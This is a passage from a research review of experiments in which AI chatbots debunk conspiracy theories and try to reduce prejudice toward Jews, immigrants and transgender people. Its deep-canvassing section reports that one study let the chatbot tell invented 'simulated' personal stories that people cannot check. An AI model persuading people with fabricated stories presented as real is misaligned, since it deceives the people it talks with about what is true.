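The events had happened after the models' training, so the researchers put a summary of news reports into the chatbot's instructions. The summary separated confirmed facts, claims that investigators had already refuted, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Trump experiment, this was the chatbot's only source of information about the event. In the Kirk experiment, it could also search the web to check facts. Even so, it sometimes insisted that Kirk's murder had never happened. The researchers excluded those cases, so the results cover only conversations in which the chatbot accepted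 the basic facts.

The August 2026 version gives these results:

| | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Days after the event | 3–11 | 6–8 |
| All participants | 789 | 1,948 |
| Participants with conspiratorial views | 472 | 1,035 |
| Fall in belief, compared with control conversation | 7.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Fall in belief, compared with fact sheet | 5.6 points | 6.6 points |

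The published sample sizes differ between versions. New Atlas reported in December 2026 that the paper had appeared in PNAS, with 1,514 participants who held conspiratorial views. That is the total in the October 2026 revision, which had 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. The August version had only 1,035 in the Kirk experiment. It is unclear why the other seven were missing, but including them barely changes the estimated drop. A 2025 preprint covering only the Trump experiment gave its size as 789 because it counted everyone who took part, not just the 472 believers.

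A seven-point fall is about half the fall Costello and colleagues found for established theories in 2024. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose participants. The 2024 experiment admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. For the new events, a language model sorted people's written answers into "yes", "maybe" and "no", and the researchers kept the first two groups. In the Trump experiment, the "maybe" group put the likelihood of a cover-up at 48.5 on average, so many of the people counted as believers were unsure.

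The researchers designed the Trump chatbot in a hurry, and its instructions contained odd shorthand such as "MEGAPERSUASION" and "EpistemicToothbrush". They removed the shorthand for the Kirk experiment and belief fell about as much, so the effect doesn't depend on it.

The researchers in the Kirk experiment also asked about support for political violence, including whether it is acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders or frighten its supporters online. These questions come closer to measuring hostility toward people than belief ratings do. Support averaged 12.0 out of 100 after either the debunking dialogue or the control conversation, but it was low to begin with, which left little room for a reduction.

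### The comparison with a fact sheet

The fact sheet alone lowered belief by roughly 1.4 points in the Trump experiment and 1.0 in the Kirk experiment, estimated by subtracting one row of falls from the other. New Atlas cites a Cornell University statement that the chatbot was about five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. That ratio depends heavily on the fact sheet's small effect. If the fact sheet had lowered belief by half a point more, the ratio would have dropped to about four in the Trump experiment. The differences between the chatbot and the fact sheet, 5.6 and 6.6 points, are more informative.

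The dialogue's advantage was less consistent on other questions. When the researchers asked participants in the Trump experiment directly whether there was a cover-up, the dialogue reduced belief in one by 3.2 points more than the fact sheet did, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation by 5.2 points compared with the control conversation, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did. In the Trump experiment, where officials had little explanation to offer beyond security failures, the dialogue didn't raise this trust.

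The fact sheet's weak effect fits the view that generic corrections fail because they don't address each believer's own reasons. A fact sheet could have included most of the Trump chatbot's information about the event, but the chatbot could pick out the facts relevant to a particular suspicion and explain why they mattered. For example, it could tell someone who found the security failures suspicious why incompetence was a plausible explanation, while readers of the fact sheet had to draw that conclusion themselves.

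However, the groups differed in more than whether the information was tailored. People in the dialogue group spent about seven minutes in conversation, had to respond, and had their theory openly challenged. Testing a written rebuttal tailored to each person's reasons, with no conversation afterwards, would help show which of these differences mattered.

### Arguing with few facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also examined how the chatbot argued. They split its replies into sentences and had GPT-4o label the strategies used in each. As a check, human coders labelled 300 of the sentences, and their majority judgment matched GPT-4o's on about 92% of the labels.

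In the Trump dialogues, the share of sentences using facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about established theories. The chatbot more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those dialogues the chatbot argued much as it did about established theories, though it said more about the harm that conspiracy theories cause.

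Belief fell by about the same amount in both experiments, even though the chatbot had more facts in the Kirk case. Large amounts of counter-evidence therefore don't seem necessary. This is compatible with the null result in *Just the facts*, because the Trump chatbot still had some facts and could point out that a theory lacked good evidence, which is also a reason to doubt it. For instance, the chatbot told one person to distinguish "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up.

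Costello, Rabb and colleagues offer another explanation. People may not have fully formed their beliefs about such recent events, and they had little evidence of their own to defend those beliefs. If so, a chatbot with equally few facts might not persuade someone who had held a theory for twenty years. The comparison between the two events can't settle this, because the researchers didn't randomize the chatbot's strategies and used a newer model for the Kirk experiment.

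### Protection against later theories

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original 472 believers about this second incident. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people (an odds ratio of 0.48). The 2025 preprint described them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the new event, which overstates the result. If 60% of the other participants expected the truth to stay hidden, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72, or a probability of about 42%, which is a large reduction but less than half.

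The Kirk experiment was a stricter test because the researchers had registered their analysis in advance and more people returned. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, a man attacked a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The researchers asked roughly 870 of the Kirk participants about this attack, and conspiratorial belief differed by only 0.1 points between those who had had the debunking dialogue and those who had not.

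They also asked about general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. Ratings were 3.0 points lower in the debunking group, a difference on the border of statistical significance. In the October revision, the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who had returned, and the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

A regression on individual changes is more encouraging, suggesting that 12% of a person's change in the Kirk experiment carried over to the church attack and 19% to general conspiracy beliefs. But this may be partly because people who readily doubt one theory also tend to doubt others.

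Protection may extend only to closely related events. A second attempt on Trump's life raises the same suspicions as the first, so arguments about one can apply to the other. Learning about Kirk's killer would do little to help people judge an attack on a church in Michigan. The church attack also inspired less conspiratorial belief to begin with, so there was less to prevent. Still, the Trump follow-up was smaller and its analysis wasn't preregistered, so protection against later theories remains uncertain.

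### People who would refuse the conversation

These experiments strongly suggest that evidence can weaken conspiracy beliefs once believers have read it. But motivated reasoning can start before that, when someone who needs a belief protects it by never listening to the other side. The experiments would not detect this because they measure what happens after a conversation has begun.

The participants had joined a paid survey, and the researchers then assigned some of them to discuss their belief with a chatbot. In the Trump experiment, 32 people (roughly 8%) quit in the debunking group, compared with 2 (about 1%) in the control conversation. In the Kirk experiment, about 3% quit in each of these groups. The results therefore probably apply to many people who would tolerate such a conversation but wouldn't seek one out.

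These findings don't apply to people who avoid surveys, distrust universities or would quit as soon as a chatbot appeared. Effects may be weaker in such people, since less open-minded participants changed less in *Just the facts*, as did people who distrusted AI or public institutions in the 2024 experiment. AI's reputation for bias could also keep people away. In the experiment on perceived political bias, the stronger treatment made participants less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20).

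Refusals can matter more than the size of the effect. The average effect of offering a conversation is the share of people who accept multiplied by the effect on those who do. If one believer in ten accepted and their belief fell by 15 points, average belief among everyone offered the conversation would fall by only 1.5 points, about the same as the fact sheet's effect in the Trump experiment. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call getting people to engage "a substantial challenge". A trial could measure the effect of the offer by randomly offering the conversation to believers and later surveying everyone, including those who declined. It would not show whether those who declined would have changed their minds if they had listened.

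## Debunking antisemitic theories and feelings toward Jews

The theories in earlier experiments mostly accused government agencies, so participants who gave one up had no particular group of people to feel better about. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who believed at least one theory that accuses Jews. They had an AI argue against the theory with some participants, and asked everyone before and afterwards how favourably they viewed Jews. This is the most direct test so far of whether correcting a belief about a group changes feelings toward it.

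### Who took part and what they discussed

The researchers started with 2,432 people from an online panel, about a third each Democrats, Republicans and independents. They asked them to rate six antisemitic theories, mixed in with other conspiracy theories and some real conspiracies. About half rated at least one of the six above the midpoint and went on to the experiment. The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The least popular, that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated, had 267 believers.

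Participants described the theory they had rated highest and their evidence for it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The debunking group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic.
- The control group talked with the same model about the pros and cons of working from home.
- The warning group also talked about working from home, then read a short message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

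The researchers instructed Claude to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding people. Rand lists some of its arguments in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*. Claude countered the theory that Jews control the media by pointing out that most major media owners aren't Jewish and that Fox and MSNBC contradict each other daily. It responded to the theory about the Rothschilds and the Soros family by noting that the Walmart heirs, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are all richer. It answered doubts about the Holocaust with the Nazis' own records of the killings.

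### Belief fell, but average feelings barely moved

The table shows how the debunking group differed from the other two groups right after the conversation, in points on 0–100 scales:

| | Compared with control group | Compared with warning group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Favourability toward Jews, all participants | +0.95 (not significant) | +0.46 (not significant) |
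| Favourability toward Jews, the 266 who began below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 |

Belief fell about as much (*d* = 0.64) as in the 2024 experiment, where it fell by 12.3 and 16.8 points, and the pattern was the same for each of the six theories. The theories weren't noticeably harder to debunk even though they are centuries old in some form and many people hold them as part of a religious or political identity.

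The difference between the two columns suggests that the warning alone lowered belief by about 4 points. Some of this may come from people trying to please the researchers, but the other 9 points required the conversation. Rabb and colleagues conclude that a wish to please can't explain their results for either beliefs or feelings.

The argument is somewhat weaker for feelings. Rabb and colleagues write in their methods section that the warning group's message called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, but in their discussion they add that it also called the belief antisemitic. Only the second version would have hinted that the researchers hoped for warmer views of Jews. Several minutes of rebuttals to an accusation against Jews are also a stronger hint than one short message. The warning group therefore makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

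Across all participants, favourability toward Jews rose by only 0.95 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval is −0.6 to 2.5, so a large average gain is very unlikely. Even if the 0.95-point gain is real, it is about a fourteenth of the change in belief. The fact-checks tested during the 2020 US election had a similar ratio, about one to thirteen.

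The average change was small partly because most participants reported no dislike of Jews to begin with. Only 266 of the 1,224, or 22%, rated Jews below the midpoint at the start. The other 78% believed at least one antisemitic theory but reported a neutral or favourable view of Jews. Some may believe that the Soros family manipulates world events but not hold this against Jews in general. Others may dislike Jews but not want to admit it in a survey, in which case the ratings would not show their hostility or any reduction in it.

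### The people who began with an unfavourable view

Among the 266, favourability rose by 7.33 points compared with the control group, which Rabb and colleagues report as a 25% increase. From these two numbers we can work out roughly where the subgroup started and ended:

starting average ≈ 7.33 / 0.25 ≈ 29

average after debunking ≈ 29 + 7 ≈ 37

The comparison with the warning group gives the same starting point of about 29 (6.07 / 0.21). The figure of 37 assumes that ratings in the control group stayed flat. If they rose, as low scores tend to do, the debunking group ended somewhat above 37.

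Even so, the subgroup's average stayed well below the midpoint of 50, so a typical member still disliked Jews after the conversation, though less than before. The survey's scale had four labels, from "very unfavorably" to "very favorably". If they were evenly spaced, "somewhat unfavorably" was at about 33, and the subgroup's average moved from just below that label to just above it.

This subgroup finding is more credible than most. Subgroup findings are often flukes, because researchers who check enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them, but Rabb and colleagues registered in advance that they would test whether the effect depended on people's initial view of Jews. A model that allowed for this fit the data clearly better, and the result is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001). Regression to the mean can't explain it either, because it would have raised the control group's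 low ratings in the same way.

The size of the gain is much less certain. The 266 participants were split into three groups of only about 90 each, and the confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 11.2 points, or about half to one and a half times the estimated gain.

The debunking dialogue also lowered belief somewhat less among people with unfavourable views of Jews, and among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall. Political party made no clear difference. Rabb and colleagues report that openly antisemitic remarks during the dialogue didn't significantly change the effect, but this claim is best ignored, because they explain in their supplement that they couldn't run the test, as only the debunking group discussed the theories.

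### What remained after five weeks

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 answered a follow-up survey five to six weeks later, at similar rates in all three groups. All three ways of measuring persistence indicate that part of the effect on belief lasted, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

The debunking group kept 80% of its initial drop in belief, while the regression on individual changes put persistence at 49%. Most of the gap between these figures comes from the control group, as a rough calculation shows:

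- Right after the conversation, the debunking group was down 14.9 points and the effect was 13.1, so the control group had fallen by about 1.8.
- If 49% of the effect remained at follow-up, the two groups differed by about 0.49 × 13.1 ≈ 6.4 points.
- The debunking group was then down 12.0 points, so the control group would have been down by about 12.0 − 6.4 = 5.6.

People in the debunking group mostly kept their lower ratings, while people who had only talked about working from home also became less confident. The comparison of the randomized groups, which accounts for this decline, still showed a significant effect on belief.

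For feelings, the regression among the 266 estimated that 53% of the original effect remained, but the comparison of randomized groups found no significant effect. This null result was likely even if about 3.9 of the original 7.33 points remained, as the 53% implies. The margin of error on the original estimate was also about 3.9 points, and it would have grown to roughly 4.5 if about a quarter of the subgroup didn't return. With that margin, a 3.9-point effect would reach significance less than half the time. The same data would also be unsurprising if the effect had disappeared completely.

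Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) argue for relying on the regression in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, based on 400 simulated experiments in which a known share of an effect persisted. Comparing the randomized groups at follow-up detected the effect in 41% of the simulations, while the regression was significant in 85% and recovered the correct share on average.

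However, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the regression is correlational, though they think serious confounding is unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Costello and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same method in their study of the Trump and Kirk shootings and call the results "merely suggestive evidence", a description that also seems right for the 53%.

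### Do the theories cause the dislike?

Rabb and colleagues argue that if debunking antisemitic theories reduces antisemitism, belief in the theories must help cause it, and Rand draws the same conclusion. The experiment is evidence against one extreme view, that the theories only express existing dislike. If that were true, weakening belief in the theories should not change the dislike.

But the researchers randomized only the conversation, so it may have improved feelings in some way other than by weakening the belief. For example, Claude argued against the Soros theory partly by saying that the family's foundations have given away more than $32 billion. People could think better of a Jewish family after learning this while still believing that it manipulates world events. Feelings toward Jews can also improve without any debunking. *Combating Hateful Attitudes and Online Browsing Behavior*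 (Bailard, Graham and colleagues, 2024) found this with a 90-second video of a student describing an experience of antisemitism.

The size of the gain is another reason to suspect a second route. Among the 266, favourability rose by more than half as many points as belief fell in the whole sample, and belief probably fell less among the 266 than in the whole sample. Either the theories were unusually important to how these people felt about Jews, or something else in the conversation contributed. It would help to know whether favourability rose most among the people whose belief fell most, but Rabb and colleagues don't report this.

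They cite one earlier experiment in support of their causal claim. Jolley, Meleady and Douglas (2019), in *Exposure to intergroup conspiracy theories promotes prejudice which spreads across groups*, had 173 people in the UK read a text claiming that Israel was behind the 9/11 attacks and had warned Jewish employees to stay home, a rebuttal of that claim, or nothing. Participants then rated their belief in theories about Jews and described Jews on scales such as "honest" to "dishonest". Both averages are on a scale from 1 to 7:

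| What people read | Belief in theories about Jews | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theory | 2.78 | 3.32 |
| Nothing | 1.93 | 2.91 |
| Rebuttal | 1.48 | 2.80 |

The conspiracy text significantly raised both belief and prejudice. The rebuttal significantly lowered belief compared with reading nothing, but the difference in prejudice was small and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.545). So the experiment supports the idea that spreading a theory can create prejudice, but not that correcting one removes it. However, most of these participants already rejected the theories, so they may have had little prejudice based on them for the rebuttal to reduce.

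It is also unclear whether the conspiracy text worked by changing beliefs. People who read it still mostly disbelieved the theories, averaging well below the scale's midpoint of 4. Hostile material might make readers colder toward a group even if they don't believe it. Jolley and colleagues reply that mere exposure to the accusation is an unlikely explanation, because the rebuttal mentioned the same accusation without increasing prejudice.

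In another experiment with 114 people, a conspiracy text lowered warmth toward Jews by about 7 degrees, a barely significant drop (*p* = 0.044). It also lowered warmth toward people on benefits by 10 degrees, although the theory had nothing to do with them. They were the only one of 12 other groups directly affected, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the text may have made people less generous toward others in general. A German experiment, *Conspiracy beliefs and negative attitudes towards outgroups in times of crises*, also found that describing crises as conspiracies worsened people's views of several outgroups.

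Prejudice may also lead people to believe the theories. Allington, Hirsh and Katz (2023), in *Correlation between coronavirus conspiracism and antisemitism*, found that people in the UK who suspected a conspiracy behind the pandemic also tended to be more antisemitic. They warn against concluding that pandemic theories spread antisemitism, since older ideological and psychological motives could have made the same people receptive to both. PsyPost's *Neutral information about Jews triggers conspiracy thinking in Trump voters, study finds* reports that neutral facts prompted conspiracy thinking even though no one had supplied a theory. Those voters were presumably already inclined to think of Jews that way.

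Jolley told PsyPost that belief in conspiracy theories and prejudice probably influence each other (*Brief exposure to conspiracy theories fuel bigoted attitudes*, 2019). This fits the evidence better than either one-way account. For some people who dislike Jews, false beliefs probably sustain part of the dislike. The size of that part is unknown, because the 266 people still held much of the belief and much of the dislike after the conversation.

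### Publication by an advocacy organization

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study and published it in November 2025. Rabb and colleagues also released it as a preprint. ADL has an interest in showing that antisemitism can be reduced, and the researchers run a public debunking chatbot, so both had reasons to welcome a positive result. Preregistration limits how much such interests can influence the main analyses, and Rabb and colleagues plainly report no average effect on feelings.

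Their abstract omits that finding, as does the press release, ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025). Both mention only the improvement among people who began with an unfavourable view. Ynet's *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* left that qualification out of its summary and reported a 25% rise in positive views toward Jews. Readers would reasonably assume this figure describes the average participant, whose view barely changed.

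A larger study could recruit only people who report disliking the group, instead of relying on the subgroup of 266. UCLA's *Comparing interventions to reduce hostility toward Jewish and Muslim Americans* outlines such a study, which would randomly assign people with unfavourable views of either group to six conditions, including ordinary fact-checking and no information. Its fact-checks don't have to be conversations with an AI, so it would mainly test the more general claim that correcting facts reduces hostility.

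## AI conversations about immigrants and transgender people

Debunking an antisemitic theory can improve feelings toward Jews only indirectly. Deep canvassing, which Broockman and Kalla tested door to door in Miami, targets prejudice directly and relies more on stories than on counter-evidence. Several teams have had chatbots try this or a similar method to change attitudes toward immigrants and transgender people.

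These experiments measured different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Policy support means agreeing with a law or a right, such as protection from being fired for being transgender. Feeling thermometers and prejudice scales are meant to measure feelings toward the group. Behaviour toward its members includes hiring, helping or insulting them. A conversation can change one outcome without changing the others. For example, someone might come to oppose job discrimination on principle and still feel uneasy around a transgender colleague.

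### How a model carries out deep canvassing

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) adapted the canvassers' method into step-by-step instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The chatbot first asks where the person stands on transgender rights. It draws out the person's values and affirms them, then tries to build understanding through shared values or a personal story. It then returns to policy, with arguments tailored to the person's values, and finally suggests something the person could do. The researchers also told it to be respectful, look for common ground instead of arguing, and keep its messages short and simple.

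In one of these conversations, a participant began by saying they didn't recognize people who see themselves as trans but could live with them. The chatbot asked whether they knew anyone transgender. The participant knew a few and had become more comfortable with them over time. The chatbot welcomed this, linked it to the compassion and fairness the participant had endorsed in an earlier questionnaire, and brought up bathrooms. By the end, the participant supported letting transgender people use the bathroom that matches their gender identity and expressed interest in contacting lawmakers.

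The chatbot asked leading questions, which may explain some of what looks like a large change for six short exchanges. Few people would answer no when asked whether transgender people deserve the same respect and fairness as everyone else. Some people may have agreed out of politeness, so their survey answers afterwards are better evidence than the conversation.

### Whose story can a chatbot tell?

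Canvassers usually tell a story from their own lives, and a language model has no life to draw on, which could be a serious handicap. Kalla told INDY Week that "the most important story is the canvassers', their personal story", but added that it doesn't matter who the canvasser is. In one field experiment about unauthorized immigrants, doorstep conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced exclusionary attitudes for at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations without the stories had no detectable effect.

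But the story may not have to be about the person telling it. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated several uses of stories that earlier studies had combined. The evidence favoured "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the outgroup, as opposed to being asked to imagine that person's point of view. A chatbot can pass on such experiences as easily as a canvasser can.

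It is less clear why hearing these stories reduces prejudice. Kalla and Broockman found that perspective-getting also changed several other things that might reduce prejudice, and concluded that it works through more than one mechanism. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses their study to show how this kind of test can depend on unstated assumptions. For instance, if a story increases empathy and reduces prejudice, the empathy may have reduced the prejudice, or the story may have caused both changes separately. If the listener's trust in a human storyteller is part of the mechanism, the same story might have less effect when a chatbot tells it.

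Researchers have handled chatbots' lack of a life story in different ways. Crabtree and colleagues allowed their chatbot to use "simulated" personal stories. In one example conversation, the chatbot mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son as she saw his courage. It gives no name or source, so she may not exist. An invented story can still describe a common experience, but people can't check it, and someone who later learned it was made up might reasonably feel manipulated.

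Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, used a social media chatbot that detected which topic a person had raised and sent a relevant message written in advance. The messages contained information and other people's experiences, told in the third person, and the chatbot encouraged people to take the perspective of those involved. Using prewritten messages prevents the chatbot from making up a story during the conversation, but also makes it less able to respond to an unexpected remark.

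### A conversation about undocumented immigrants

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues report the clearest test of an AI canvasser in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to discuss either immigration or their smartphone preferences with a language model, using the same conversation structure for both topics.

Right after the immigration conversation, prejudice was lower (*d* = −0.12) and support for pro-immigration policies was higher (*d* = 0.14) than in the control group. Both effects are small. If prejudice scores followed a bell curve, about 55% of the people who discussed immigration would score below the control group's average. The effect of debunking on belief in antisemitic theories was about five times as large, but people selected for believing a theory have more room to change than a general sample,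 many of whom may already have viewed immigrants favourably.

Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale (*p* = .005). The researchers ran this follow-up during the 2024 presidential election, when immigration was bitterly contested, so participants had probably heard many hostile messages in the meantime. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect on attitudes toward people than Rabb and colleagues found for feelings toward Jews.

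How much of the original effect survived is uncertain. An earlier version of the abstract, under the title *Deep canvassing using AI*, put the effects at five weeks at 30% to 40% of their initial size. The current version has dropped this estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2.56 points:

- If 2.56 points were 30% to 40% of the initial effect, that effect would have been between 6.4 and 8.5 points.
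- For an effect that large to give a *d* of only 0.12 or 0.13, the standard deviation would have to be about 50 or more.
- On a 0–100 scale, this would require half the participants to answer 0 and the other half 100.

The two figures therefore probably come from different calculations. With a more typical standard deviation of 25, a *d* of 0.12 would be 3 points, and most of the effect would have remained after five weeks. The current abstract gives no five-week figure for policy support.

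Costello and colleagues also examined which parts of the conversations went along with a change in attitudes. The strongest predictor, for both prejudice and policy support, was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience with immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict change in this way.

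This is nearly the reverse of the finding for conspiracy theories, where dialogues stopped working once researchers removed the counter-evidence. One reason may be that conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can contradict, while coldness toward immigrants often doesn't depend on any single claim. But a story also contains information. Someone who has never met an undocumented immigrant may learn from a story what an undocumented immigrant's life is like, which could correct a vague, mistaken impression that the reader would never have stated as a belief.

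Another weakness of the transcript analysis is that, unlike in the comparison with the smartphone group, nobody randomized who went through the sequence. The sequence required participants to admit a lack of experience, and people willing to admit this to a chatbot may be more open to changing their minds whatever it says next. Researchers could test whether the stories caused the change by randomly assigning some participants to an AI that tells stories and others to one that only gives facts, much as the doorstep experiment on unauthorized immigrants did with human canvassers.

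### Matching arguments to moral values

Crabtree and colleagues combined the canvassing script with moral matching, which means basing an argument on values the listener already holds. In November 2024, their participants filled in a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to emphasize care and fairness, and conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. The chatbot received each person's scores and was supposed to fit its arguments to them. For example, it might tell someone who valued care that discrimination causes suffering, or cite medical associations to someone who valued authority.

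The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to this conversation or to no conversation at all. They measured warmth toward transgender people, agreement with statements about equal rights and legal protection, and willingness to sign a petition, share messages online or discuss the issue with friends. The table gives their estimates after adjusting for differences between the groups, including those created by dropouts:

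| | Right after the conversation | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people | +3.9 degrees | +1.7 degrees (not significant) |
| Support for rights and protections | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to act for the cause | +0.23 standard deviations | +0.04 (not significant) |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded substantially within a week. The fading is clearest for intended actions, where even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.17, is below the original effect. The estimate for policy support didn't shrink, but it lost statistical significance because only 1,155 people answered the second survey, which made the estimate less precise. For warmth, the interval at one week runs from −0.7 to 4.7 degrees, so the effect might have disappeared or remained intact.

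The immediate effects are also less certain than those Costello and colleagues found. The control group had no conversation, so a pleasant chat alone might explain some of the gains. A wish to please could also have influenced what people said they would do. The chatbot openly argued for transgender rights and ended by suggesting actions, and minutes later the survey asked people whether they would take such actions.

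Participants also dropped out at different rates, with 12.2% of the conversation group leaving in the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If many of those who left disliked being lectured about transgender rights, the people who stayed would look more tolerant even if the chatbot had changed nobody's mind. When the researchers assumed the most unfavourable pattern of dropouts, the lowest plausible effect on warmth was −2.0 degrees and the effect on policy support could also be negative, but the effect on intended actions remained positive. The true pattern was probably less extreme, and the usual corrections for dropouts barely changed the results.

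Among participants who finished, those who started out colder toward transgender people warmed somewhat more. The estimated difference is small, about 2.7 degrees for every 50 degrees of initial warmth, and Crabtree and colleagues think it arose because people who already felt warm had less room to improve. The pattern fits Rabb and colleagues' finding that feelings toward Jews improved mainly among people who had disliked them. Participants who cared most about loyalty, authority and purity changed less on policy. A week later, warmth also seemed to have faded more among conservatives, though these subgroup results were exploratory.

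The chatbot often failed to match its arguments to a person's moral concerns. Another language model rated the transcripts and found that the chatbot relied most on fairness in roughly nine out of ten conversations, even with people who cared more about other things. It appealed to both of a person's two main moral concerns in 36% of conversations, to one of them in 48% and to neither in 16%. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training, the examples in its instructions or the topic itself may have led it to favor fairness.

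Right after the conversation, participants whose two main concerns both matched the chatbot's arguments had gained about 4.8 degrees more warmth than those with no match, controlling for moral profile, politics and engagement. But the researchers didn't randomize the match, and people who explained their views more fully may have made it easier for the chatbot to find a matching argument. A week later, matching no longer predicted warmth.

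Randomized evidence gives less reason to think that tailoring matters. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared messages tailored to the recipient, interactive conversations and a generic message on controversial policy issues. Neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Crabtree and colleagues reply that personalization may help more when it continues throughout a conversation, but their experiment can't test this because no group received generic arguments.

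### Replicating the doorstep script online

Offer-Westort and colleagues stayed closer to the original Miami study. They based their chatbot's messages on the scripts of that study's transgender allies and benchmarked its effects. Canvassing is expensive and can't reach everyone, so a chatbot with a fraction of a canvasser's effect could still do more good overall if it talked with many more people.

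The estimated reductions in anti-transgender prejudice were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and for who had dropped out. But the groups again lost people at different rates, and the range of possible effects included zero when the researchers did not assume that their adjustments had corrected for this. The replication therefore provides some evidence that an automated script can reduce prejudice, but does not firmly establish it.

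Dropout was uneven in two studies with quite different chatbots, which suggests that AI canvassers, like debunking chatbots, may lose some of the people they most need to reach. Someone who finds a conversation about transgender people unpleasant can close a chat window more easily than they can walk away from a canvasser at their door.

### Drawing the group boundary differently

In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get White Americans to see Latine immigrants (immigrants from Latin America of any gender) as part of a shared "we". Instead of using deep canvassing, they started from a theory in social psychology that people favour members of their own group, so widening the group should extend this favour to former outsiders.

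All participants first wrote a few sentences about immigration. GPT-4o then either changed the subject to technology or spent five rounds arguing for one of these views:

- Immigrants and other residents are all Americans with a shared future.
- Immigrants can be both Latin American and American, and these identities are compatible.
- Immigrants are a separate group whose language and values create problems.

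Compared with the technology conversation, both inclusive arguments made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group (*d* = −0.32 for shared identity and −0.29 for dual identity). The dual-identity argument also made them more likely to see immigrants as both Latin American and American (*d* = 0.39). Neither argument led people to see everyone as a single group. The divisive argument had no significant effect on any of these views, perhaps because people resisted its open hostility or because the chatbot kept mentioning a common American identity while making it.

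How people categorize immigrants is different from how they feel about them or which policies they support. The study didn't measure warmth toward immigrants, and neither inclusive argument significantly increased the belief that diversity benefits society. The study also measured two kinds of intended help and one actual behaviour. The shared-identity argument made people more willing to take action for immigrants, such as signing petitions (*d* = 0.24), but the dual-identity argument didn't. Neither argument made people more willing to give money or goods.

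For the behavioural measure, participants could leave an email address with up to three organizations that help immigrants. Jeboda and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure either, but sign-ups were rare, averaging 0.27 per person in the control group. The confidence interval for the shared-identity conversation runs from 0.13 fewer sign-ups per person to 0.20 more, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about half to a rise of three-quarters. The result is therefore weak evidence that the conversation didn't affect helping.

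The researchers also propose that people became more willing to act because they no longer saw immigrants as separate. Their experiment showed that the conversations changed how people categorized immigrants, but this change was only correlated with willingness to act. That correlation was no longer significant when they excluded everyone who had misidentified the chatbot's main topic.

Those exclusions are a problem for the whole comparison. Under the original rule, 65% of the shared-identity group would have failed this check, many because they thought the chatbot had argued for dual identities. The researchers relaxed the rule for that group, which cut its failure rate to about 35%, compared with only 2% in the control group. Two people who read the conversations without knowing the group assignments confirmed that the chatbot had nearly always made the intended argument. Still, excluding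 many inattentive or unreceptive people from one group and hardly any from the other can create a difference that the conversation didn't cause.

Most participants brought up whether immigrants were in the country legally, often in their first message. The chatbot's arguments didn't distinguish between documented and undocumented immigrants, so they mostly didn't address a common reason for excluding immigrants. Debunking dialogues seem to work partly because they address the reasons people give for their beliefs. Jeboda and colleagues also told the chatbot to argue rationally instead of appealing to emotion, and they suggest trying stories or perspective-taking next.

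### Why changed attitudes may not change behaviour

One explanation for the lack of effect on sign-ups is that persuading people and getting them to act require different things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Participants talked with an AI either about a real petition, on a topic such as child poverty or nuclear disarmament, or about something neutral. They could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address. Talking about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

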